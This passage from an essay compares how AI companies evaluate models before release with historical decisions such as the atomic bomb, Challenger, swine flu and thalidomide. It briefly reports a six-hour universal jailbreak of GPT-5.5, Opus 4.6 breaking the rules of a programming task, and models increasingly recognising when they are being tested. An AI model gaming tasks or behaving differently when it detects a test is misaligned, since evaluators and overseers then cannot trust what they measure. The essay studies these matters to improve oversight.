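Evaluators often work on a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through development. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5. UK AISI and Apollo both had early checkpoints of Opus 4.6. If the model changes afterwards, the evaluators' findings may not apply to the released version.

UK AISI later confirmed that its conclusions about Opus 4.6 appeared to hold for the final model, but it could not do the same for GPT-5.5. Its experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that got past the model's safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix, but UK AISI was unable to test the final configuration properly before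 the public release. A lack of time may not have been the reason, but the gap is the same as in the invented release, where no outsider tested the rebuilt safeguard.

### How far the defences go

Automation is the companies' main answer to complaints about short testing periods, and it is partly persuasive. Software can run overnight what would take people weeks, so a week of testing today covers much more than a week of testing did in 2022. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes how the company re-ran jailbreaks from earlier testing to make sure they no longer worked, and used automated attackers to look for new ones. At Anthropic, an automated comparison of results caught Opus 4.6 breaking the rules of a programming task. Staff had found the same fault in Opus 4.5 by reading transcripts.

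A model can become too capable for automated tests to rule out danger. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research that they could no longer show it was below the danger threshold. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests had the same problem. For AI research, Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. A review on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, argued that capabilities were advancing much too fast for Anthropic to keep up its formal procedures. Automation saves time on questions that people already know how to test. It would have helped Apollo much less, because Apollo first had to design its experiments.

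Another defence is that the last few days are only the end of a longer process. Anthropic tests many snapshots during training, including some without safety training, and uses the highest score any of them achieved on a dangerous capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 describes the same practice. OpenAI likewise used weaknesses in early versions of GPT-4o to design tests for later ones. This is a good defence of the time a company's own staff get, since they may know a model well by the time it is finished, but it doesn't address the complaint of outside evaluators, who usually arrive near the end. UK AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before its launch, which Anthropic called "fairly short notice", according to miclchen. Companies could address this complaint by giving outside evaluators snapshots throughout training too.

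Testing an early version of a model may be enough if little changes before release, but somebody has to test the model after a late change to know that the change was small. OpenAI said that the checkpoints it gave to testers were almost identical to the final models. That may be true of many checkpoints, but Anthropic found that snapshots of the same model had different dangerous strengths, with some better at biology and others at cybersecurity. Early versions of Opus 4.6 also sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or Arabic.

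The same goes for successive releases. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored almost the same on a standard coding test (80.9% and 80.8%), but on a test of reasoning about unfamiliar patterns, the score rose from 38% to 69%. When UK AISI showed each model a single simulated conversation and asked whether it was a test, Opus 4.5 recognised it 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. A reviewer who had shortened the review because the coding scores were so close would have been relying on tests that the new model was much better at spotting.

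## What happened when few people knew about the atomic and hydrogen bombs?

Most records of how AI companies decide on a release are still private, but the records of the American decision to use the atomic bomb in 1945 are open. They include diaries, minutes and the order itself, so historians can often tell who knew what on which day, though they still disagree about who made the decision.

The United States built the atomic bomb in a secret programme, the Manhattan Project. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, estimates that it employed about 125,000 people at its peak and 500,000 in total. Perhaps 6,000 to 10,000 of them were scientists. Only a handful of top officials in Washington knew about the bomb, according to the U.S. Army (1957) history of the decision to use it. A brigadier general who innocently suggested that the Army look into atomic energy came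 under intensive investigation. As late as June 1945, John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war, shocked a White House meeting by mentioning the bomb, although everyone there already knew about it.

The scientists who understood the atomic bomb best had no role in policy. In 1941 President Roosevelt assigned policy to a small political committee, and Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran wartime research, told the atomic scientists not to discuss policy. Ord thinks this was a big mistake, because the scientists did much of the best thinking about how the bomb would affect the postwar world. He would have asked them for written advice without promising to follow it.

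### From a harbour to a city

On May 5, 1943, two years before Germany surrendered, the five men who oversaw the project, known as the Military Policy Committee, discussed a target. According to IEER, an American research institute, they preferred the Japanese fleet at Truk, a Pacific island, to any target in Germany. If the bomb failed to explode in Germany, the Germans might learn from it, whereas at Truk it would sink. IEER calls this a decision, but it was closer to a first preference, because there was no bomb yet and the target later changed from warships to cities. The country stayed the same. In April 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army, wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan".

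Harry Truman became president when Roosevelt died on April 12, 1945. On April 25 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told him that the bomb would probably be ready within four months and proposed a committee to advise on it. The Interim Committee had eight members:

- Stimson, as chairman, and his assistant George Harrison, an insurance executive
- James Byrnes, Truman's personal representative, who became secretary of state in July
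- Ralph Bard, under secretary of the Navy
- William Clayton, an assistant secretary of state
- three leaders of wartime science: Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton

A panel of four physicists advised the committee: Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. Groves and General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, attended some of its meetings.

According to the Army's account, Stimson wanted the Interim Committee to consider when, how and whether to use the bomb. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014) quotes the committee's official task, which covered wartime controls, publicity, and postwar research and legislation. The committee first met on May 9. On June 1, 23 days later, it unanimously recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. Arthur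 Compton recalled that the bomb's use had seemed "a foregone conclusion" from the start.

Groves later explained that the purpose of the committee was "not so much to obtain its advice" as to show Americans and foreign leaders that the War Department had not decided alone and that people outside the military had shared the decision. Groves was only one of the people involved, and Stimson may have had other motives. But Stimson wrote that he had reached the same conclusions as the committee independently. If the committee could not have changed the outcome, its members added less scrutiny than one would expect from eight people.

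### Who was missing from the room

The committee approved a different plan from the one the Air Force was preparing. *Four Days in May* (Malloy, 2009) traces the difference through diaries and minutes. On May 28 a separate Target Committee of officers and project scientists chose Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata. It recommended aiming at the centre of the chosen city and ignoring the factories, which were mostly on the outskirts.

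The next day Stimson and Marshall discussed targets without knowing about that recommendation. Marshall suggested bombing a naval base first and then, if necessary, warning people to leave certain industrial areas before destroying them. On May 30 Stimson sent for Groves and demanded the target report. Groves said he would rather show it to Marshall first, but Stimson insisted. He then removed Kyoto, which he had visited in the 1920s, from the list.

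On May 31 the Interim Committee discussed the subject over lunch and into the afternoon, by which time Marshall had left. Nobody present was an expert on Japan. Some members raised the idea of a harmless demonstration, but Oppenheimer thought that only an attack on real buildings would be convincing. Stimson said that they could not concentrate on a civilian area, and he accepted Conant's suggestion of a war plant surrounded by workers' houses. The planners intended to aim at the city as a whole. Stimson had the authority to reject that plan, but Groves apparently never told him about it, and the description he approved was different.

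Secrecy did more damage at another meeting, on May 29, about whether to soften the demand that Japan surrender unconditionally. Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state and a former ambassador to Japan, wanted to assure the Japanese that they could keep their emperor, because he believed the fear of losing him was the greatest obstacle to surrender. Stimson was sympathetic but advised waiting. He wrote in his diary that it had been "an awkward meeting", because he could not discuss the bomb in front of some of those present. Grew recorded only that there were "certain military reasons, not divulged" for waiting.

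The group of at least seven people broke up without settling anything, and from then on officials planned the bombing and the surrender terms separately. Malloy thinks they had almost certainly lost their best chance to consider the two together. Stimson tried again in July at Potsdam, where Truman was meeting the British and Soviet leaders, but little time remained, and Byrnes and Truman refused. Nobody can know whether Japan would have accepted Grew's terms, but the government could have had the discussion in May by clearing a few more people to hear about the bomb.

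### Where the objections stopped

Several people objected to how the government planned to use the bomb. Leo Szilard, who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, initiated some of the attempts in the table.

| Objection | People behind it | What they wanted | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit to Byrnes, May 1945 | Szilard and the chemist Harold Urey | To dissuade him from using the bomb | Byrnes rejected their arguments |
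| Franck Report, June 11 | Seven scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck | A demonstration in a desert or on a barren island | The scientific panel advised against it on June 16 |
| Dissent from the committee, June 27 | Ralph Bard | A few days' warning to Japan | The plan stayed the same |
| Szilard's petition, July 17 | About 70 scientists | No use of the bomb until Japan had seen the surrender terms and refused them | Neither Truman nor Stimson saw it before Hiroshima |

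The Franck Report focused mainly on what would happen after the war. It warned that a country that had secretly built such a weapon and used it without warning would struggle to win trust for an agreement to ban it. The scientific panel considered the report's proposals but saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Serious arguments supported this conclusion. A demonstration might fail, only two bombs would be available by August, and Byrnes feared that Japan would move American prisoners to the site. But judging whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender partly required knowledge of Japan, and Oppenheimer later admitted that the panel "didn't know beans about the military situation".

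A wider poll of scientists had a different result. Arthur Compton had more than 150 members of the Chicago laboratory polled on five options, and about two thirds preferred a preliminary demonstration, on either a military target or an uninhabited place. The rest were split between using the bomb fully and not using it at all. Secrecy also limited what people in the same laboratory knew of each other's activities. John Simpson, a young physicist there, recalled in the CERN Courier that he had not known what Franck and Szilard were doing.

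Bard was the only Interim Committee member to dissent, and he did so 26 days after joining the unanimous recommendation. More time therefore changed one member's mind, but his dissent did not reopen the question.

New evidence did not lead officials to reopen the question of warning Japan either. At a White House meeting on June 18, an effective argument against a warning had been that nobody could be sure the bomb would go off. A test in New Mexico on July 16 removed much of that doubt. According to the Army's history, the men at Potsdam evidently saw no need to reconsider the warning. A bomb dropped from an aircraft could still fail, but a careful review would have scheduled a second discussion to follow a test result like this.

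The petition came a day after the test. *Szilard Petition* (Szilard, 1945), a page from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, lists 70 signers besides Szilard, while the Army counts 64. Ord writes that Byrnes blocked the petition, but this seems doubtful, because the known meeting between Byrnes and Szilard took place in May, before Szilard wrote it. According to the museum, Groves looked for evidence of wrongdoing after the war that he could use to punish Szilard. Ord adds that the petition encouraged Groves to fire many of the signers.

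### Did Truman decide?

The order to use the bomb is dated July 25, 1945. General Thomas Handy, the acting Army chief of staff, sent it to General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the strategic air forces in the Pacific. Stimson and Marshall had approved it. Spaatz was to drop the first bomb on one of four cities as soon as the weather allowed after about August 3, and to drop more as they became ready. Truman did not sign this order or any other order to use the bomb.

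The Army's history nevertheless calls the decision Truman's, "his and his alone". Truman agreed, writing in 1955 that he had made the decision and had told Stimson that the order would stand unless he heard otherwise. Historians have since questioned this. Hunt, in *The Atomic Bombs and the End of World War II*, finds very little documentary evidence that Truman ever made an affirmative decision. Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), goes further and argues that Truman took no part in the decision to use the bomb.

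Truman's one major decision was to spare Kyoto, according to Wellerstein's account as summarised by a reviewer for S-USIH, a society of intellectual historians. He made it in the mistaken belief that Kyoto was a civilian city and Hiroshima a military target. The bombing of Nagasaki on August 9 appears to have surprised him, and the next day he ordered the atomic bombing to stop.

The evidence suggests that Truman had some control over the bombing but did not weigh whether to use the bomb. Malloy found no sign that any senior official had ever considered that question, though they argued about how, where and when to use it. By late July the bombing would go ahead unless somebody stopped it, and the second bomb did not need a separate approval, so the view that Truman let a process already under way continue is right on this point.

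However, the process did change when someone with authority intervened. Stimson saved Kyoto with Truman's support, and Truman stopped further atomic bombings and rejected Stimson's proposal about the emperor. Both men therefore made choices, even if neither decided whether to use the bomb. Their power to intervene depended on what they knew, and if Wellerstein is right, Truman misunderstood both the target and the timetable.

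### A race that one side had left

Fear of a German bomb had started the project. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Britain who showed in 1940 that a bomb was practical, argued that the best answer to a German bomb would be the threat of a similar one. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Walker finds it hard to imagine that the United States would have invested so much without credible reports of a German project.

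Ord thinks that racing Germany was reasonable given what people knew. Germany had started early and spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the bomb. But it had also driven out many of its best physicists, and by Ord's account it stopped trying to build a bomb in 1942. The Americans did not know it had stopped. In 1943 some of their scientists, afraid that Germany would poison Allied food with radioactive material, began theoretical work on doing the same.

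By December 1944 an American intelligence mission had enough information to conclude that the German work was still experimental. The project sped up anyway. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left because he decided that his reason for being there was gone. IEER says he was the only one to do so. The work continued for other reasons: ending the war with Japan, avoiding an invasion, impressing the Soviet Union, and justifying the money spent. Byrnes told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Ord calls this a terrible reason to drop a bomb, and according to the Army's history, it probably could not have produced the decision by itself.

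The Americans had some excuse for not noticing sooner that the race with Germany was over. According to the Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable Nuclear Spies*, they became confident of this only after they had gained access to German scientists. But once they were confident, nobody in charge seems to have asked whether a project begun to deter Germany should continue on the same terms. *Bad history meets bad journalism* (2015) says that after Hiroshima the project's publicists played up the race heavily because it made good drama and seemed to justify the work.

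Knowing more about a rival can slow a race or speed it up. Ord suggests that some American scientists would have stopped if they had known in 1942 that Germany had given up. But the Germans would probably have expanded their own project if they had known how far the Americans had got.

### The hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. Most experts had expected the Soviets to need four or five years to catch up, according to *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*. But Bush and Groves, who had been closest to the wartime decisions, had expected the American monopoly to last much longer.

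The United States now had to decide whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. This time an official body of experts considered whether to build the weapon at all. The General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, met from October 28 to 30, 1949, with Oppenheimer as chair. All eight members present advised against a crash programme. Six thought the country should never produce such a bomb. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other nations to join it in renouncing the weapon.

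The five commissioners then split, with three against the programme and two in favour. Truman referred the matter to Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal. These formal bodies had 15 members in total, counting Lilienthal once. Others pressed for the bomb, including military leaders, members of Congress and the physicist Edward Teller. On January 31, 1950, the three officials recommended to Truman that the work go ahead, although Lilienthal had misgivings. The meeting is usually said to have lasted about seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Soviets could build the bomb, was told that they could, and approved the work.

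The review had taken three months, so the seven minutes are a poor measure of it. The advisers' written objections had reached the top of the government. They lost because the president and most of the people around him thought that a Soviet hydrogen bomb would be worse if the United States had none. The Soviet bomb turned out to be real, unlike the German one. Ord dates the American test of a fusion device to 1952 and the Soviet test to 1953, though most of the Soviet device's power came from fission.

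### Checking the calculations

A small secret group can also make technical mistakes that outsiders might catch. In 1942 Teller worried that the heat of a nuclear explosion might start a reaction in the air or the oceans that would spread around the world. His colleagues made further calculations and concluded that this could not happen. They were right, but no outsider reviewed their work, and they had a strong wartime motive to continue.

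Ord compares this with a 1954 hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo. The designers predicted an explosion equal to five million tons of TNT and got about three times that, because a form of lithium they had assumed would contribute nothing added a great deal to the explosion. They had spent longer on their calculation than the scientists of 1942 had on theirs, and they knew more. Their mistake shows that very able people can share a false assumption without noticing, and that adding colleagues who share it would not help much. But one mistake in a different problem does not tell us how likely the 1942 group was to be wrong.

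Ord therefore recommends that a "red team" build the strongest case for not proceeding, and that a separate group of scientists analyse the problem from scratch to see whether they reach the same answer.

The project's history supports the second check. American scientists spent two years assuming that a uranium bomb should use slow neutrons, which would have made the bomb fizzle. British scientists knew this was wrong, but the head of the American uranium committee filed their report away without showing it to his researchers. Mark Oliphant, an Australian who worked on the British project, had to fly to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. Sharing the knowledge more widely corrected the error and brought the bomb closer.

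### What wider knowledge might have changed

In a report that Langosco (2022) reviews in *Linkpost*, Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis conclude from the scientists' failures that a person who wants to affect decisions reliably must be the decision-maker. They argue that prestige, expertise, good arguments and access to leaders are not enough, and their examples include Szilard and Niels Bohr. Bohr, one of the most famous physicists alive, urged Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 to tell the Soviets about the bomb in order to avoid an arms race. Churchill angrily rejected the idea. Roosevelt had told Bohr he agreed, but the following month he and Churchill privately resolved to keep the project secret and put Bohr under surveillance.

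The hydrogen bomb decision supports their argument, because eight official advisers were overruled even though they all agreed. But scientists did sometimes have influence. Szilard helped persuade Roosevelt to start the American programme, and Oppenheimer's panel was influential when it advised using the bomb. Scientists seem to have had the most influence when they asked for something officials already wanted. Langosco accepts only a weaker version of the argument, that people who want influence must understand the institution they want to influence. A commenter on his review added that the scientists were experts on building the bomb, not on using it, so officials had no particular reason to defer to them.

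Fully informing more people would have been most likely to change the details. Grew could have argued about surrender terms with the bomb in mind. Stimson could have learned where the bombers would aim, and Truman could have learned what kind of place Hiroshima was. After the July test, somebody might have asked to discuss a warning again. None of this would have required telling the public, or even most of the project's scientists.

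A better process probably would not have stopped the United States from using the bomb. Truman's main advisers favoured its use, and the war was killing people every week. In a Gallup poll from August 1945, which American Heritage reports, 85% of Americans approved of the bombings. They answered after the bombs had fallen, so the poll cannot show what they would have said beforehand, but it gives little reason to think that a wider public would have refused. Even Szilard, who later objected, had written to Bush in January 1944 that international control would hardly be possible unless atomic bombs had been used in the war, according to The Nuclear World's *Scientists and Politicians*. A better process also probably would not have secured that control in 1945 or 1946. A report from the Future of Humanity Institute, which Langosco cites, found that this would have taken radically different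 historical circumstances.

The atomic bomb is also an unusual case to compare with AI. The government built it to kill people in a war already under way, whereas a company releasing an AI model usually hopes that nobody will get hurt. Ord warns against using this history as a guide to other technologies. The failure to get information to people who already had authority carries over best, because it did not depend on whether the war was right or wrong. An AI company can make the same mistake if its chief executive approves a safeguard based on a summary while the engineers are installing a different one.

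## How have deadlines and project momentum affected other high-stakes decisions?

In 1945, secrecy kept officials from hearing what they needed to know about the atomic bomb. In January 1986, the people in charge of launching NASA's space shuttle *Challenger* didn't hear about the danger either, even though it wasn't secret. Worried engineers had one evening to argue against a launch already set for the next morning. Three other decisions, about a vaccine, a nuclear crisis and a sleeping pill, help show how much a shortage of time matters.

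### The night before the Challenger launch

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's two booster rockets. Morton Thiokol, a contractor, built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed them. On January 27 forecasters predicted about 26°F (−3°C) for the planned launch time the next morning, far colder than at any earlier launch.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident used testimony to reconstruct the day before the launch. Thiokol's engineers met at about 2:30 p.m. and agreed that the cold was a serious concern. At 8:45 p.m. they presented their charts on a conference call that eventually included 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any previous flight. On that flight, hot gas had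 leaked past the first O-ring in a joint and deposited soot. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, feared that colder, stiffer rings would seal too slowly. He had been trying to get data on this since October but could not quantify the danger.

NASA's managers disputed Thiokol's recommendation. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight launched at 75°F. George Hardy, a deputy director at Marshall, said he was appalled by the advice but wouldn't launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. He said NASA might have to wait until April under such a rule.

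Thiokol asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that they weren't getting through. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, reversed the recommendation without polling the engineers. Nobody could prove that the boosters weren't ready. Lund later explained that Thiokol usually had to show NASA that they were ready, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready".

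A colleague at Marshall had suggested warning Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's manager, decided not to. At about 11:30 p.m. Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich, but only to tell him that rough seas might stop ships from recovering the boosters. Mulloy thought his own level of management had already settled the O-ring question. Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore, the launch director and the director of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. *Challenger* exploded 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

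The commission concluded that the launch would have been highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts, and that Thiokol's managers had given way to please a major customer. The commission may have been a little too confident about the decision-makers. Marshall's director, William Lucas, learned at 5 a.m. that some people at Thiokol had initially advised against launching. He saw the signed recommendation to launch and did not pursue the matter. At 9 a.m. another contractor, Rockwell, told Aldrich that it could not assure him the ice on the launch pad was safe. Aldrich took this as unease rather than a refusal, and continued. A short message that Thiokol had raised a concern and then withdrawn it might not have stopped him either.

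The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a rival explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the disaster (Aerossurance, *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). She argued that over several years, managers and engineers had come to treat O-ring damage as normal. In her view, the managers followed NASA's rules and did not knowingly risk the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

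Much of the testimony fits this view. NASA had known since 1982 that a failed joint could destroy the shuttle. After worse damage in 1985, it imposed a formal restriction on launches, which Mulloy waived for six flights in a row. The booster project did not classify the erosion as an anomaly, so no anomaly reports reached Aldrich. The Presidential Commission said that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally accepted it as a flight risk.

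A telephone call to Aldrich might have saved the crew if the main fault was poor communication. But if Vaughan is right, the caller would also have had to explain how the standard had slipped, and few people inside the project were well placed to do that.

### Making a vaccine and giving it

In early 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Harvey Fineberg, a doctor who later studied the government's response, told WNYC Studios that one of them got out of his sickbed for a forced march, collapsed and died. Experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, the worst flu on record. In March President Gerald Ford announced a programme to vaccinate the entire US population before December.

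Vaccinations started on October 1 and stopped on December 16, after doctors had reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often paralyses people and sometimes kills them. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine, and the pandemic did not occur.

In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Neustadt and Fineberg reconstructed, for the next health secretary, the 1976 decision to vaccinate Americans against swine flu. Plenty of people knew about the plan, and Congress voted $135 million for it. But in the closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg trace much of the trouble to a memorandum by David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control, who wanted an answer within two weeks.

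The memorandum combined two decisions: whether to make the vaccine and whether to inject the whole population. Manufacturers arguably had to start preparing the virus and buying eggs to grow it in immediately, but the decision on mass vaccination could have waited. Because Sencer put both into one request, mass vaccination had to be decided by the manufacturing deadline, and everyone from him to the president had two weeks to examine it. Neustadt and Fineberg would have had the government make the vaccine but hold back mass vaccination until an agreed trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

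One objection to storing the vaccine is that it protects nobody until it is used, and flu might spread faster than health departments could organise. Leading sceptics in the states told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of another outbreak. They had opposed the programme, so their estimate may have been optimistic, and two months could be a long time in a pandemic. But under the actual programme, the sceptical states were still unprepared six months after Ford's announcement.

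One of Sencer's advisers, Stallones, later described the reasoning as a table with four boxes, covering a pandemic or no pandemic, with or without a vaccination programme. In his table, only a pandemic without a programme led to avoidable harm. He counted the harm from wrongly refusing a programme but none from wrongly approving one, which left out the cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome that followed.

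Another adviser, Alexander, asked what evidence would make the government change course, when, and to what, but nobody answered him. He also suggested stockpiling, but so mildly that his colleagues could barely remember it later. Sencer and his superior refused to estimate the probability of a pandemic, so Ford had no estimate to lower as the summer passed without another outbreak. Officials reviewed the programme in June, July and December, but Neustadt and Fineberg thought they really reconsidered it only in December, if at all, when millions of people had already been vaccinated.

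### Six days in October 1962

President Kennedy had less than a week to decide how to respond to Soviet missile bases in Cuba, and a mistake could have started a nuclear war. He made the decision with a close circle of advisers, according to Coleman's *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4*. On October 22, 1962, he told the public about the missiles and announced a naval blockade.

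In a broadcast that December, transcribed in the American Presidency Project's *Television and Radio Interview* (1962), Kennedy said that about 15 people had worked on the decision for five or six days and had frequently changed their views because every option had serious disadvantages. He thought that if they had had to act within a day, they would probably not have chosen "as prudently as we finally did". He did not say what they would have chosen instead, but he was under some pressure to take quick military action. In a recording quoted by WRVO (2012), Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, told him that many people would consider a blockade "a pretty weak response".

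The group used the time to compare the possible consequences of each option. The secretary of defense could advise on what the military could do, and the secretary of state on how allies would react. The blockade appealed to Kennedy partly because it was a small first step. He could still escalate if it failed, whereas he could not have taken back an attack.

Kennedy also recalled that when he showed the evidence to members of Congress on the day of his announcement, several of them preferred a different response. He thought they would probably have agreed with him if they had spent five days on the alternatives. But they may simply have disagreed, and Kennedy was judging his own decision seven weeks after it had worked.

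This is still the strongest case for giving a small group more time instead of more people. Secrecy probably helped, because public demands for action might have shortened the discussion. But a small group can also agree too easily. Kennedy recalled that his advisers had been unanimous and wrong about Cuba in 1961, when the United States backed a failed invasion by Cuban exiles.

### A sixty-day clock

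In August 1962 President Kennedy gave a medal to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who had taken a long time to review a drug application. The drug company Merrell had applied on September 12, 1960 for permission to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill already widely used in Europe. Merrell had five tons of it waiting in American warehouses, according to Warsh (2018).

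The law let a company start selling a new drug if the FDA raised no objection within sixty days. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), the agency had only seven full-time and four part-time reviewers for all new drugs. Kelsey, who had joined in August, recalled in an FDA interview that her supervisors gave her thalidomide because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review.

Kelsey reviewed the reports on patients, a pharmacologist reviewed the animal studies, and a chemist reviewed the manufacturing. Any of the three could hold up the application, and all of them found problems. Merrell had sent about thirty doctors' reports, most of which Kelsey considered closer to testimonials than to scientific studies.

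According to Kelsey, the FDA could declare an application incomplete if it explained what was missing. The company, Merrell, then had to send more evidence, and a new sixty-day period began. The burden of proof therefore stayed with Merrell, whereas in the Challenger case it had shifted to the people with doubts. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* states instead that Kelsey had to prove the drug was unsafe to refuse it, but her own account is more convincing.

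The extra time mattered because the first evidence of danger arrived after the original deadline. On December 31, 1960, seven weeks after the first sixty days ran out, a British journal published a doctor's letter about painful nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time. Kelsey read it about a month later and wondered what the drug might do to a fetus over most of a pregnancy if a few months of it could harm an adult's nerves. Merrell had no adequate data on this. On November 30, 1961, the company told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link to birth defects. Merrell withdrew its application the following March, nearly 18 months after submitting it.

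Kelsey's review kept thalidomide off the American market until doctors elsewhere discovered the danger to fetuses. She had not predicted deformed limbs, and she was very surprised by the news from Germany.

Merrell pressed hard for approval throughout. Its representative, Joseph Murray, bombarded Kelsey with calls, letters and visits, which went beyond ordinary lobbying, according to the historian Swann in UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. The company wanted to catch the Christmas season, when sedatives sold best, but missed two Christmases. It also had a serious argument for approval, because people sometimes killed themselves with barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills, and doing so with thalidomide was very hard. If the drug had been safe, the delay might have led to more deaths.

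The review also didn't stop Merrell from distributing thalidomide. While the application was pending, the company gave the drug to more than 1,000 doctors, ostensibly for trials, and told some of them not to worry much about keeping records. The FDA learned how many doctors had received it only after Merrell had withdrawn the application. It eventually traced about 17 affected children in the United States. About half of their mothers had got the drug abroad. An AI review that covers only public release leaves a similar gap if a company can already give the model to its staff and partners.

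### Numbers, time and the right to say no

| Decision | Who knew | Who could stop it | Time | What settled the outcome | Later conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 1986 | 34 people on the call, but not the top launch officials | Thiokol's managers, by keeping to their advice; NASA's managers | About nine hours from the engineers' first meeting to the reversal | Four managers overruled their engineers | Commission: flawed communication and pressure from a customer. Vaughan: gradual acceptance of damage |
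| Swine flu, 1976 | Officials and expert advisers, then the public | Health officials, the president and Congress | Two weeks to decide; six more months before the first injections | Reports of a serious side effect | Neustadt and Fineberg: officials should have decided separately on making and giving the vaccine |
| Cuban missiles, 1962 | About 15 advisers | The president | Five or six days | Advisers changed their minds as they compared options | Kennedy: a decision in the first day would probably have been less prudent |
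| Thalidomide, 1960–62 | Three main reviewers and their supervisors | Any of the three reviewers could hold the application | Sixty days, repeatedly renewed | Evidence from Europe | Carpenter, cited by Warsh: Kelsey belonged to a team using new professional standards |

The number of people involved explains little about how these decisions turned out. The Challenger call had more than twice as many participants as Kennedy's group and eleven times as many as the thalidomide review. When Reinartz asked at the end of the call whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke, although Boisjoly and Thompson had objected strongly within the previous hour. Their own managers had just overruled them, and another dozen engineers in the same position would probably have kept quiet too. Adding Aldrich to the call would have been more useful, because he had the authority to delay the launch.

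At the FDA, each extra reviewer brought a different skill. The chemist, Lee Geismar, could read German and found translation mistakes in Merrell's documents. She could also hold the application without Kelsey's agreement.

Extra time helped when people could use it to learn something or change their plans. Kennedy's advisers examined more options, and Kelsey received new evidence. One more day probably wouldn't have given Boisjoly the data he had sought for three months, but it would have let NASA wait for warmer weather. Thiokol first suggested delaying only until noon or the afternoon. In the swine flu programme, Ford had six months between his announcement and the first injection, but he benefited little from them because nobody had decided what would make him stop.

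The right to say no seems to have mattered most, though it is hard to separate from time, since Kelsey gained time by refusing. Its effect also depended on who held it. After Hardy said he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice, Thiokol could have stopped the *Challenger* launch by repeating its advice against it, but NASA was its customer. Kelsey's salary did not depend on Merrell, and she could tell the company that its evidence was incomplete without first showing that its drug was dangerous.

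### How a project gathers momentum

Project momentum is the tendency of a project to continue regardless of new evidence, because people have committed money, dates and reputations to it. It can happen even when nobody is reckless. Once there is a launch date, waiting will definitely cause problems for the people making the decision, while the danger may never materialise. They therefore start to demand stronger evidence for stopping than for going ahead. Mulloy wanted proof that NASA needed a 53-degree rule, but he accepted 24 safe flights, none of them as cold as the coming launch, as enough evidence that it could manage without one.

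Each success can make the next warning seem weaker. After six waivers without a disaster, a seventh would have looked routine. The people who granted the earlier waivers also had a personal reason to resist a new rule, because it would have implied that they had been wrong.

Public commitments have a similar effect. Ford had told the country that everyone should have the vaccine. If he had dropped the plan in July, he would have had to explain why the danger that justified it in March no longer did. OpenAI made a smaller commitment of this kind when it sent invitations to the GPT-4o launch party before testing had begun.

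Merrell also had plenty of momentum, with tons of pills in storage and the Christmas sales season approaching. But the FDA made the decision, and it did not bear the company's losses from delay, though Kelsey understood those losses and sympathised. At NASA and Thiokol, by contrast, the people who judged the danger also had to answer for any delay.

### The decisions nobody investigated

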